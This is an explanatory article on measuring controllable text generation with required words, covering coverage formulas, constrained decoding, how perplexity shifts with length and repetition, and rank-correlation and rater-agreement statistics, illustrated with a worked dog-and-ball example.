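# Evaluating controllable text generation: what coverage, perplexity, self-BLEU and human commonsense ratings can and cannot show

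## What are the four measures, and what is each meant to show?

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with a property chosen in advance, such as a topic, a positive or negative sentiment, or the presence of particular words. Control over words is useful when a translator needs a client's terminology in the output, or a writer wants a story built around a few keywords. Papers call the words that an output must contain concepts, keywords or lexical constraints, and "required words" covers all three. In *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, Gârbacea and Mei (2022) note that researchers use "conditional", "controlled" and "constrained" generation almost interchangeably. They propose reserving "constraint" for a statement that can be tested on the output. Required words fit that definition well.

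A model can include every required word and still write badly. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026), Lorandi and Belz scored the outputs of twelve systems for control, fluency and diversity. Research on generating text with required words often adds a fourth property, commonsense. Common proxies for these properties are coverage, perplexity, self-BLEU and human ratings.

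### The CommonGen task

Much of the evidence on required words comes from one benchmark, *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). A model receives three to five concepts, each a common noun or verb, and must write a simple, grammatical sentence that uses them all and describes an ordinary scene. Inflected forms count, so a model can use "throws" for "throw". For *dog, frisbee, catch, throw*, a good answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it".

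Lin and colleagues took the concept sets from captions of photographs and videos, since a random set such as *apple, fold, rope* might not fit any ordinary scene. The dataset has 35,141 concept sets and 77,449 sentences written by people. No two concepts that occur together in a test set occur together in the training data, so a model cannot simply recall a sentence it has seen. The typical failure in 2020 was a sentence like "dog throws a frisbee", which is more or less grammatical but describes something implausible. Researchers still use the benchmark. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested their method on it, alongside function calls and database queries, in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*.

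The measures are easier to compare on a small example of the same kind, in which the required words are *dog, run, ball, park* and four systems return one output each.

- **Output A:** "A dog runs after a ball in the park." All four words are there (with "runs" for "run"), the sentence is well formed, and the scene is one that anybody has watched.
- **Output B:** "Dog run ball park." All four words are there in exactly the form requested, but this is a list and not a sentence. A reader can guess at a scene, though the text does not describe one.
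- **Output C:** "A ball runs after a dog in the park." The words are there and the grammar is as good as in A. The situation is absurd, because balls do not chase dogs.
- **Output D:** "A puppy chases a ball across the park." This is good English about a plausible scene, and it means nearly the same as A. Only "ball" and "park" appear, however. "Puppy" has replaced "dog", and "chases" has replaced "run".

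Only A meets all of the task's requirements. Real systems also make the mistake in C. When Tian, Zhang and Peng (2023), in *BOOST*, swapped the positions of "customer" and "employee" in the input to a GPT-3 model, it wrote that an "employee watched a customer prepare food". How serious the fault in D is depends on the purpose, since a reader of stories would not mind it but a client who had insisted on a particular term would.

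### Tokens, probabilities and ways of steering

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue", "green" or "clear" is likely and "refrigerator" is not. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

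The same numbers yield a probability for a whole text, as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The lecture slides *N-gram Language Models* (2026) spell this out for a three-word text, treating each word as one token:

P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat)

The upright bar means "given". If the three factors were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2, the product would be 0.0001. A longer text nearly always has a smaller product because it has more factors, so measures built on probability usually take some kind of average per token.

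An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For example, "runs after" is a 2-gram and "in the park" is a 3-gram. Outputs A and C share six of their eight 2-grams, although they describe very different events. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so "ran", "runs" and "running" all have the lemma "run". Outputs A and C count as containing the required word "run" only if words are compared by lemma.

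Researchers steer a model in three main ways. The first is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. Lin and colleagues trained the model T5 on inputs that began "generate a sentence with", each paired with a sentence written by a person. The second approach leaves the model unchanged and alters the token probabilities while it writes. In the standard version that Dang and colleagues describe, software sets the probability of any token that would break the requirement to zero and rescales the rest. For required words, this means preventing the text from ending before every word has appeared. Tian and colleagues use a gentler method, training a small second model to shift the large one's probabilities. The third way is prompting, which means requesting the words in an instruction. In *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation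 for Large Language Models* (2023), the models received CommonGen concepts in a prompt template and no training on the task. Many systems combine these approaches.

How a method steers the model affects how its scores should be read. Dang and colleagues point out that setting some tokens' probabilities to zero at each step distorts the model's distribution over texts, so a method can include the required words but damage the rest of the sentence. It also matters whether the model is told the required words. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) did not give them to its model, Llama-3.1 8B, and enforced them only during generation. The aim was to isolate the effect of the search method, but the paper acknowledges that this makes the task much harder and rules out numerical comparison with earlier CommonGen results.

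### The four measures

Coverage is the share of required words that appear in the output, averaged over all outputs, and is meant to show control. Lin and colleagues compare lemmas, while some other papers report the share of outputs that contain every required word. In the original CommonGen results, coverage ranged from 49% for the weakest model to 97% for the best, with people at 99%. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) shows that methods that enforce the words during generation can now reach 100%, even with an old model such as GPT-2 large.

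Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, per token, and a lower value means the text is more predictable. It is usually used as a measure of fluency. The model that supplies the probabilities, called the scoring model, is normally different from the one that wrote the text. Fred Jelinek and colleagues proposed perplexity in 1977 to describe the difficulty of speech recognition tasks, and it was later adapted to grade prose. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) equates text that is "natural" and "fluent" according to a model with text of low perplexity. Lin and colleagues also used perplexity to check human writing, treating especially high values under GPT-2 as one sign that a crowd worker was submitting poor sentences. Lorandi and Belz prefer a related measure, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which corrects for how rare the words are.

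Self-BLEU is meant to show how diverse a set of outputs is. It adapts BLEU, an older machine translation score based on the n-grams that a candidate translation shares with one or more reference translations. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) compute BLEU for each generated sentence, using the other generated sentences as references, and then average the scores. A high value means that the outputs resemble one another, so diversity is low. They were concerned about a known defect of text generators at the time, which could collapse into producing one sentence, or a few near-copies, over and over. Because self-BLEU compares outputs with one another, it can be computed for outputs A to D together but not for output A alone.

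Human raters judge either commonsense or fluency. A commonsense rating scores how plausible the described situation is. Tian and colleagues had three crowd workers score each sentence from 1 to 4 and took the average. A fluency rating scores how well formed the language is. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, give the typical wording as "Is the language in the output fluent?" and list grammar, spelling, choice of words and style among the criteria. Raters can also choose between two sentences, as five graduate students did for Lin and colleagues. Celikyilmaz and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for almost all text generation, but they say people are badly placed to judge diversity. A rater who sees a single sentence cannot know how often the system has written something similar.

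### Validity and reliability

Each measure stands in for a property that cannot be measured directly. The score may fail to track that property, which is a problem of validity, or it may change when the measurement is repeated, which is a problem of reliability. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) borrows both terms from educational testing.

Marks in a language exam can contain both systematic and random errors. If the marking scheme rewards specialist knowledge of some subject, fluent speakers who lack that knowledge will lose marks however many times they resit the exam. This systematic error harms validity. If marks vary because one examiner was tired and another was generous, the errors are random and harm reliability, but averaging over more examiners reduces them.

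Repeating a text measurement can mean scoring the same outputs again, scoring a different sample of test items, or using different raters. Scoring the same outputs again gives the same result if the measure is a fixed calculation, but the result may change a lot if the score comes from a language model with some randomness. Suppose two systems score 0.39 and 0.42. Xiao and colleagues argue that one cannot tell whether such a gap reflects the systems or noise without knowing how much the scores vary between repeats.

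Studies that test a measure, known as meta-evaluations, usually check its validity by correlating it with human ratings. Noise in either the measure or the ratings lowers the correlation, which in theory cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the reliability is 0.81 for the measure and 0.64 for the ratings, the maximum is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. A middling correlation may therefore be partly due to noise in the ratings.

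### Rank correlation and agreement coefficients

Meta-evaluations often ask only whether a measure puts things in the same order as people do. A rank correlation expresses this as a number from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Suppose people rank four systems 1, 2, 3, 4 and a measure ranks the same systems 1, 3, 2, 4. Kendall's tau looks at pairs: of the six possible pairs, five are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the differences d between the two ranks of each system:

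ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8

One swap has produced two rather different numbers, so a reader needs to know which coefficient a paper reports.

An automatic score's correlation with human ratings also depends on what is being ranked. Lin and colleagues compared two rankings of their six models, the human ranking weighted by coverage and the ranking by SPICE, which compares the scene in an output with the scenes in human-written sentences. The Spearman correlation was 0.94. Tian and colleagues correlated an automatic commonsense score with human ratings of individual sentences, and their working version reached 0.28. Ordering six systems by their averages is far easier than ordering single sentences, so these figures don't show that SPICE is three times as good.

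*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring consistency between raters, stresses that correlation is different from agreement. If one rater gives three sentences scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the scores correlate perfectly but never match. The simplest measure of agreement is how often raters give the same answer, but it overstates their consistency when one answer is much more common than the others.

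An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Let two raters mark 100 sentences as sensible or not, with each of them marking 90 as sensible. Even if they marked at random at those rates, they would agree on about 82 (81 as sensible and 1 as not). Suppose they in fact agree on 86. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22

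So 86% agreement is only a modest improvement on guessing. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing ratings and can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Squaring the differences, for example, makes a 3 against a 4 count as 1 and a 1 against a 4 count as 9. Labels such as "fair" or "substantial" often accompany these coefficients, though James notes that researchers do not all accept the same thresholds.

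High agreement is evidence of reliability, but James is clear that it does not establish validity. If the raters of output D can see the list of required words, they might all mark it down because "dog" is missing. They would agree almost perfectly, but their average score would still be a poor rating of its commonsense.

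## Did the output use the required words?

Coverage is the easiest of the four measures to automate. A program only has to compare each output with a list of words. Different programs can give very different numbers, though, because papers differ in what they count as a match and how they summarise the matches.

### Three formulas and two matching rules

Suppose a system has produced N outputs. Let Rᵢ be the set of required words for output i, and let Fᵢ be the set of those words that the program finds in the output. |Rᵢ| and |Fᵢ| are the numbers of words in these sets.

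- Average coverage = (1/N) × Σ |Fᵢ| / |Rᵢ|
- Share of outputs with all required words = (number of outputs with |Fᵢ| = |Rᵢ|) / N
- Share of outputs with any required word = (number of outputs with |Fᵢ| ≥ 1) / N

Exact matching accepts a word only in its listed form, usually ignoring capitalization. Lemma matching compares dictionary forms. With *dog, run, ball, park* as the required words, the four outputs from the running example score as follows.

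| | Exact matching | Lemma matching |
|---|---|---|
| A: "A dog runs after a ball in the park." | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B: "Dog run ball park." | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| C: "A ball runs after a dog in the park." | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| D: "A puppy chases a ball across the park." | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average coverage | 75% | 87.5% |
| Share with all words | 25% | 75% |
| Share with any word | 100% | 100% |

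The same four texts score from 25% to 100%, depending on the formula and the matching rule. Under exact matching, only B contains every required word, though it is not a sentence. A falls short because it uses "runs" instead of "run". Exact matching still makes sense where the form matters, as with a client's terminology. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Yelp and News datasets require every keyword in the form given, whereas CommonGen accepts any inflection.

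An output with all the required words scores 1 toward average coverage, and an incomplete output can still score above 0. The share of outputs with all the words therefore can't exceed average coverage, which can't exceed the share with at least one word. The gaps can be large even for good systems. Zhang and colleagues list NADO, a method in which a small trained model steers GPT-2 large, at 97.1% average coverage on CommonGen but only 88.8% complete outputs. With about four required words per output, missing 2.9% of them means missing an average of 0.116 words per output. If no output misses more than one word, 11.6% of outputs are incomplete, which is close to the 11.2% reported for NADO.

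The same table lists a search method called A\*esque decoding with 97.8% average coverage and 97.9% complete outputs, which is impossible for one set of outputs under one matching rule. Zhang and colleagues mark the 97.9% as their own rerun of the system, so the two figures presumably describe different outputs.

Lemma matching also comes in several versions. A lemmatiser is a program that guesses the dictionary form, or lemma, of each word in a text. Lorandi and Belz used the spaCy lemmatiser and, in a second version of the score, added possible lemmas from the LemmInflect library. Zhang and colleagues instead listed every inflection of each required word in advance. They counted a match only if a space, a comma or the end of the text followed it, so that "car" would not count inside "carpet".

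### Keyword control under shared conditions

Papers on steering methods tend to use their own datasets and scoring programs, so their results are hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz reran twelve systems under shared conditions. They began with 380 papers from a 2023 literature search. Of these, 110 presented a new model or method, and 44 of those controlled sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten systems had public code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics did not match the others', then added two widely cited systems and two large language models given only instructions.

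Every system used the settings from its original paper, but all were tested with the same opening texts, three random seeds and scoring. Most did worse than their papers had reported.

Four of the twelve systems accept keywords. C BART revises a text by inserting and replacing words until it contains the keywords. BOLT adjusts the token probabilities to favour the keywords but does not force them to appear. Falcon 40B and LLaMa2 70B received an instruction, either alone or with two worked examples. The test used seven sets of four keywords, such as *router, Linux, keyboard, server*, and the systems had to use them whatever the opening text was about. The full test had 7,231 openings, but BOLT was so slow that it ran on only 35 of them.

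| System | Any word, exact (%) | All words, exact (%) | Lemma average, spaCy (%) | Lemma average, extended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 |
| BOLT | 99.0 | 26.7 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| LLaMa2 70B, instruction only | 89.8 | 27.6 | 57.9 | 60.2 |
| LLaMa2 70B, with examples | 62.5 | 17.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 63.6 | 28.8 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| Falcon 40B, with examples | 77.1 | 27.0 | 53.3 | 55.6 |

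BOLT's "any" score is almost perfect and level with C BART's, but its "all" score is only 26.7%. That puts it behind three of the four prompted set-ups, although the gaps are at most about two points and BOLT's standard deviation is 7.8. Its lemma average of 65% means that a typical output contained between two and three of its four required words. The rise from 26.7% to 65% can't all be credited to lemma matching, because the "all" score counts only outputs that contain every word, while the lemma score averages the share of words covered.

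C BART's row contains another result that looks impossible. The system scores 100% on exact matching but 98.9% on one of the lemma scores, even though a word that appears in exactly the required form should also match by lemma. Lorandi and Belz think the lemmatiser probably made mistakes. If the required word were "saw", meaning the tool, a lemmatiser might treat it as the past tense of "see" and mark it as missing. The extended lemma score, which considers more candidate forms, is 100%. An error of about one point matters little when systems score 40% and 65%, but it can reverse the order of two systems that both score around 99%.

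The results also depended on the openings. With worked examples, LLaMa2 scored much lower on two of the four datasets than on the other two, so its standard deviation on "any" was nearly 40 points. Different openings would have given a quite different average.

### Newer models that receive only an instruction

Falcon 40B and LLaMa2 70B date from 2023, and prompted models have improved a great deal since. Chen, Xu and colleagues reported keyword accuracy of 86.2% for GPT-4 and 68.3% for LLaMA2-13B-chat in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (2024). Half of their keyword tasks asked for something more complicated than inclusion, such as leaving a word out or using one of two words. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time when its only instruction was to include the keywords.

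Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) ran the broadest test on CommonGen in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*. They took 192 sets of four concepts, arranged each set in all 24 possible orders, and asked 36 models for a sentence that used the words in the order given. Average lemma coverage, regardless of word order, ranged from 54% for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 to 98.9% for Llama 3.1 405B. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the best current systems probably match or exceed 98.9%.

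The gap between LLaMa2's 58% and Llama 3.1's 99% reflects differences in the tasks as well as the models. Lorandi and Belz's task is harder for any model because it asked for words like "torpedo" and "infantry" in texts whose openings could be about anything, while CommonGen's concepts belong together in an ordinary scene.

Small additions to the request can lower scores again. When Sakai and colleagues also required the words to appear in a specified order, Llama 3.1 405B's score dropped from 98.9% to 74.4%. The number of required words matters too. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keyword-inclusion rules at once. The strongest models' compliance held steady up to a certain number of rules, then fell more sharply.

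A prompted model's coverage score depends on the wording of the instruction as well as on the model. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek Chat, to use a given keyword exactly once in answering a task that did not mention it. They complied 77.4% of the time when the rule was phrased as a positive requirement, 55.3% when it was phrased as a prohibition, and 44.3% as something to avoid. Most failures came from leaving the keyword out rather than repeating it. The effect of wording varied widely between models. Claude Haiku's results hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet did slightly better under some of the negative wording.

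### Decoding that guarantees the words

A model instructed to use certain words may still leave them out. Guaranteeing that the words appear requires control over the choice of tokens, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, GeLaTo.

At each step the software needs to know how likely it is that all the missing words will still appear if it picks a given token next. GPT-2 cannot supply that number directly, because somebody would have to add up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a hidden Markov model (HMM) to imitate GPT-2. An HMM is an older and much simpler kind of language model, which moves between a fixed number of hidden states and picks each token according to the current state. What comes next depends only on that state, so an algorithm can add up all the continuations efficiently. When the base model has had no training on the keyword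 task, each candidate token gets a weight, which the software then rescales into a probability:

weight = P(token | text so far) × P(all required words appear | text so far, token)

GPT-2 supplies the first factor and the HMM supplies the second. Suppose the text so far is "A dog runs after a", and "ball" and "park" are still missing. GPT-2 might give "cat" a probability of 0.3 and "ball" 0.2. If the HMM estimates the chance of including all the required words as 0.1 after "cat" and 0.5 after "ball", the weights are 0.03 and 0.10, so "ball" becomes more likely than "cat". Ending the text here has zero weight because two words are missing, and so does any token after which the missing words could no longer fit within the maximum length. The software never picks a token with zero weight, so the finished text must contain every required word.

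Later methods express the requirement as a finite automaton, a machine that reads a text token by token, moves between states that record what has appeared so far, and accepts the text only if it finishes in an approved state. For CommonGen, *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* builds one that accepts any surface form of each concept. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) extends the HMM approach to a more compact type of automaton, which keeps the computation manageable for complicated patterns. One such pattern requires some keyword to occur on both sides of a separator such as "and".

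When several methods offer this guarantee, coverage cannot distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues compare GeLaTo with InsNet, which starts from the keywords and inserts words between them. Both reach 100% coverage, but GeLaTo's BLEU score against human-written sentences is 30.3 and InsNet's is 18.7 when the base models have not been trained on the keyword task. In *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, the new method and its HMM-based predecessor also both reach 100%, with BLEU scores of 32.1 and 29.0.

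Sun and Meel's results show that outputs can satisfy every required pattern and still differ in quality. On 500 tasks, their method and a rival called XGrammar both satisfied every pattern. XGrammar only blocks tokens that would make the pattern impossible, regardless of how likely a natural completion is. With Gemma-4-E2B, GPT-5.6 Luna graded the outputs at 2.48 out of 4 for Sun and Meel's method and 1.84 for XGrammar. In one case, XGrammar wrote a good sentence, repeated the word "end" 46 times, and added the last required element just before the length limit. GPT-5.6 Luna satisfied 61.2% of these patterns when given only an instruction. This does not contradict the 98% for GPT-4o, because these patterns are much harder than plain word inclusion.

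The evidence for using BLEU to compare methods that all score 100% on coverage is weak. Across the systems that Tian and colleagues tested, BLEU correlated at 0.91 with coverage and at about zero with human ratings of commonsense. The correlation with the ratings may be unreliable, because the researchers collected the ratings in separate batches and warn against comparing scores between batches.

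A guarantee also holds only for the matching rule, length limit and software that come with it. Tian and colleagues measured GeLaTo's coverage at 99.3%, not 100%. The lemmatiser can't explain the output they print for *table, dog, game, walk, fireplace*, "A dog is playing a game on a table next to a fireplace", which lacks "walk". They do not explain the omission. A system may also fail to finish. Ctrl-G, a successor to GeLaTo that needs a larger automaton, finished fewer than half of Sun and Meel's tasks, mostly because it ran out of time or memory on the larger patterns.

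### Errors that a word check cannot detect

Output B is an extreme case of a text that contains the required words but has no meaning. Actual systems produce milder cases. For the fireplace example, A\*esque decoding produced a sentence about people playing video games "at their dining room with fireplaces, tables, and dogs". All five concepts are present, but the last three are little more than a list at the end of the sentence.

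A word can also appear in the wrong sense. "After a run of bad luck, the dog missed the ball at the Park Hotel" contains all four required words in their exact forms, but "run" is a noun and "ball" may mean a dance. GeLaTo's lists of inflections include "snow", "snowing" and "snowed", so a noun can satisfy a request for a verb, or vice versa. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark on conflicting instructions, includes stricter requirements that specify a keyword's part of speech or dictionary definition. String comparison alone can't check these requirements, because a person or program has to interpret the sentence.

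Coverage also can't detect reversed roles. Outputs A and C have identical coverage under every formula above, and so would two sentences that swap the customer and the employee, as in the GPT-3 example from Tian and colleagues. Requiring the words to appear in the order *dog, run, ball, park* would rule out C, but it would also rule out the sensible sentence "In the park, a dog runs after a ball".

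Another example from Tian and colleagues starts from *ant, eat, telephone*. GPT-3 wrote that an ant "was seen eating a telephone", while their own system wrote "An ant eating a dead fly on the telephone." Both have full coverage. Among the GPT-2-based systems in their human evaluation, GeLaTo had 99.3% coverage and an average commonsense rating of 2.45 out of 4, while a version of their own method that aimed only at commonsense had 90.9% coverage and a rating of 2.64. That version included fewer of the required words, which may have made sensible sentences easier to write, but choosing between the two by coverage would still have meant choosing the one rated less sensible.

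Output D has the opposite problem, since it loses half its coverage for using "puppy" and "chases". Zhang and colleagues told their raters that "jog" does not count as "run", and under such a rule 50% is the correct score for D. Accepting synonyms would require deciding how close in meaning a word must be (does "animal" count as "dog"?), and coverage would lose the simplicity that makes it attractive.

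### Longer outputs cover more words

Adding words to an output can raise its coverage but almost never lowers it. For example, any text scores 100% if the required words "dog run ball park" are appended to it. A longer text also gives a model more chances to use an awkward word naturally. Length limits vary a good deal between studies. Sun and Meel allowed 64 tokens, while Chen and colleagues allowed 300 for their keyword tasks, so equal coverage in the two studies would not mean equal performance.

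The problem is more serious when coverage is a training target, because a model can then learn to pad its sentences. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raised this concern in *Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance*, where they used coverage as part of the reward for a CommonGen system. They present the link between length and coverage as an intuition and did not test it separately, though their results offer some support. Their starting model averaged 12.4 words per sentence and 88.7% coverage. Four versions that also trained on the concept sets from the test data averaged 14.0 to 14.9 words and more than 98% coverage. However, length is evidently only part of the explanation, because these versions differed from the starting model in other ways, and a guided search raised the starting model's coverage to 94.4% while shortening its sentences to 11.4 words.

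Their remedy was a length score that penalises any output with more than twice as many words as there are required words:

length score = min(2 × number of required words / number of words in the output, 1)

With four required words, an output of up to eight words gets the full score of 1, and one of sixteen words gets 0.5. Lu and colleagues gave this score a tenth of the weight of coverage during the guided search, so it served mainly to choose the shorter of two candidates with equal coverage. In the running example, B and D get 1, while A and C, at nine words each, get 0.89. The bare list (B) therefore ties with the good sentence (A) on lemma coverage and scores higher on length. Lu and colleagues' system relied on a third component of the score, based on perplexity, to rank A above B.

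## What does perplexity respond to?

Perplexity can rank output A above output B ("Dog run ball park") because "run" rarely follows "dog" directly in English texts, and "ball" rarely follows "run" directly, so a language model should give B's tokens very low probabilities. But many things besides bad grammar change those probabilities, and some have little to do with how well a text reads.

### From token probabilities to a score

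Suppose a scoring model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. The probability of the whole text is their product, 1/256. Perplexity turns this into an average per token by inverting the product and taking the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N) = 256^(1/4) = 4

Software usually works with logarithms, since the product for a long text is too small to store accurately. The loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Here the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, which average 1.39, and exp(1.39) is again 4. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) explain in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* that at a perplexity of k, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally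 likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, which requires a probability of 1 for every token.

If the text then repeats itself for four more tokens, each with a probability close to 1, the product is still about 1/256, but N doubles. Perplexity therefore halves, from 4 to about 256^(1/8) = 2, even though the first four tokens are unchanged and the repetition makes the text worse.

### Testing a model or testing a text

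Researchers have long used perplexity to compare language models. They score the same human-written text with each model and prefer the model with the lowest perplexity. In controllable generation, they instead keep the scoring model fixed and vary the text. Recent papers call the result "generative perplexity", and *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* calls it "forward perplexity". As *Open CDLM* (2026) points out, this differs from the generating model's perplexity on unseen human text, so a "perplexity of 20" reported without explanation could refer to either.

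Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why the swap matters. For texts of length L:

- human text, scored by the model under test: L × log(perplexity) = H(human text) + D(human text ‖ model)
- generated text, scored by a fixed model: L × log(perplexity) = H(generated text) + D(generated text ‖ scoring model)

H is entropy, which measures how varied a source of text is. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. On human text, H is the same for every model, so a lower perplexity must come from a smaller gap. On generated text, H depends on the system under test, so perplexity can fall either because the system's texts are closer to what the scoring model predicts or because they are less varied.

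A generator that always writes the most probable text can get a better (lower) perplexity than one that perfectly imitates the scoring model. For example, if the scoring model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to the only three possible texts, each one token long, a generator that produces them in those proportions has a perplexity of 2.83. A generator that always writes the most probable text has a perplexity of 2.

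### Length, repetition and punctuation

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, describe their study as the first systematic test of whether perplexity is a suitable measure of text quality. They used GPT-2 large to score 2,786 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that editors had rated highly, so they could assume the text was good. They reasoned that a measure of quality should give all these passages similar scores, and worse scores once the passages were damaged.

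Perplexity varied with passage length. Passages ranged from 3 to 481 tokens, and most of those under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. In one example, a sentence about Nero's rulings pleasing the lower class scored 77.3, and the next sentence, "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity", scored 187.9. When the two sentences were joined, they scored 60.6.

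The drop comes from context. If the first sentence has the same perplexity in the joined text as it does alone, the second must have a perplexity of about 40 there, compared with 188 when it stands alone. A preceding sentence about Nero makes his name and a comment on his popularity more predictable than they would be at the start of a text.

Perplexity also falls as text gets longer when newer models do the scoring. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to score two explanations of a credit decision, adding one sentence at a time. The perplexity of a version in connected prose fell from 117.9 after one sentence to 15.1 after all six. For a version that listed the factors in near-identical sentences, it fell from 491.3 to 4.65. This is a problem for research on required words, where outputs are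 often a single sentence. Outputs from Lu and colleagues' systems averaged 11 to 15 words, well within the range where Wang and colleagues found the widest scatter.

To test repetition, Wang and colleagues copied the last few tokens of each passage onto its end, imitating a model that has got stuck.

| Change to the passage | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | Passages whose perplexity rose |
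|---|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | 3,546 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 | 1,333 | 70% |
| Last token repeated 3 times | 87.8 | 251 | 25% |
| Last 5 tokens repeated once | 50.2 | 71 | 39% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 60 | 2% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 3 | 0% |

Repetition also lengthens a text, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but this is not a separate effect, because extra tokens lower perplexity when they are easy to predict. Repeating ten tokens twelve times raised the mean length from 87 to 196 tokens. If the added tokens all had a probability of 1, the perplexity of a passage of average length would drop from 30 to about 4.5, close to the 4.8 in the table. The scoring model evidently gave the repeats probabilities close to 1.

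Removing only the final punctuation mark also raised mean perplexity, from 169 to 280, and removing every mark raised it to 690. A reader would hardly notice a missing full stop, so a 65% increase is disproportionate.

### A few short texts dominate these means

The standard deviations in the table weaken part of this argument. For the unaltered passages, the standard deviation is more than eight times the mean. Perplexity can't go below 1, so a spread that wide requires a small number of very large values. For example, a set of 37 passages with a perplexity of 31,000 and 2,749 passages with a perplexity of 1 would have about the same mean and standard deviation. Another sample of Wikipedia passages could easily have produced a mean of 350 or 480.

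When Wang and colleagues repeated the last token once, mean perplexity fell by 43%, but perplexity rose in 70% of the passages (last column), as a quality measure should when text gets worse. The mean probably fell because some of the short "passages" are headings, which WikiText marks with equals signs. An additional equals sign is easy to predict, unlike a second full stop after an ordinary sentence. Repeating the last equals sign three times in a heading about mobilization and violence cut its perplexity from 953 to 370.

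The evidence on longer repeats is much stronger. Perplexity rose in only 2% of passages when the last ten tokens appeared twice, and in none when Wang and colleagues added three or more copies, so the result would hold whichever average was used.

The punctuation result is the least reliable of the three. Its standard deviations are again many times the means. One sentence's perplexity fell from 140 to 107 when it lost its full stop, while that of a line from a list of band members rose from 711 to 50,442 without its brackets and dashes. In a set of 2,786 passages, that line alone would raise the mean by about 18 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower starting mean in this test (169 instead of 412) to not filtering out the shortest texts. Keeping those texts should have reduced the average length, but it was 102 tokens, compared with 87 in the filtered set, so the two tests probably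 used different selections of text.

### Ways of averaging perplexity

A mean of perplexities is only one way to summarise a set of outputs. Researchers can also average the losses and take the exponential once, at the end, or they can report the median. Suppose that systems X and Y each write five outputs of equal length, with these perplexities:

| | Perplexities | Mean perplexity | Exponential of the mean loss | Median |
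|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 20, 30, 40, 50, 2,000 | 428 | 75 | 40 |
| System Y | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Y looks four times better than X by the mean, but worse by the other two summaries. The exponential turns one large loss into a very large perplexity, so averaging perplexities gives that output far more influence than averaging losses does. The median has the opposite weakness. If the fifth output of X is gibberish, a median of 40 does not show that one in five outputs failed. Publishing the distribution, or at least the median and the share of very high scores, would be more informative than any single average.

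When texts differ in length, a researcher must also choose whether to give equal weight to each text or to each token. If each token has equal weight, a 481-token passage counts about 160 times as much as a 3-token heading. With the same words and the same model, the mean perplexity of the two Nero sentences scored separately is 132.6, pooling their tokens gives about 107, and joining the sentences before scoring gives 60.6.

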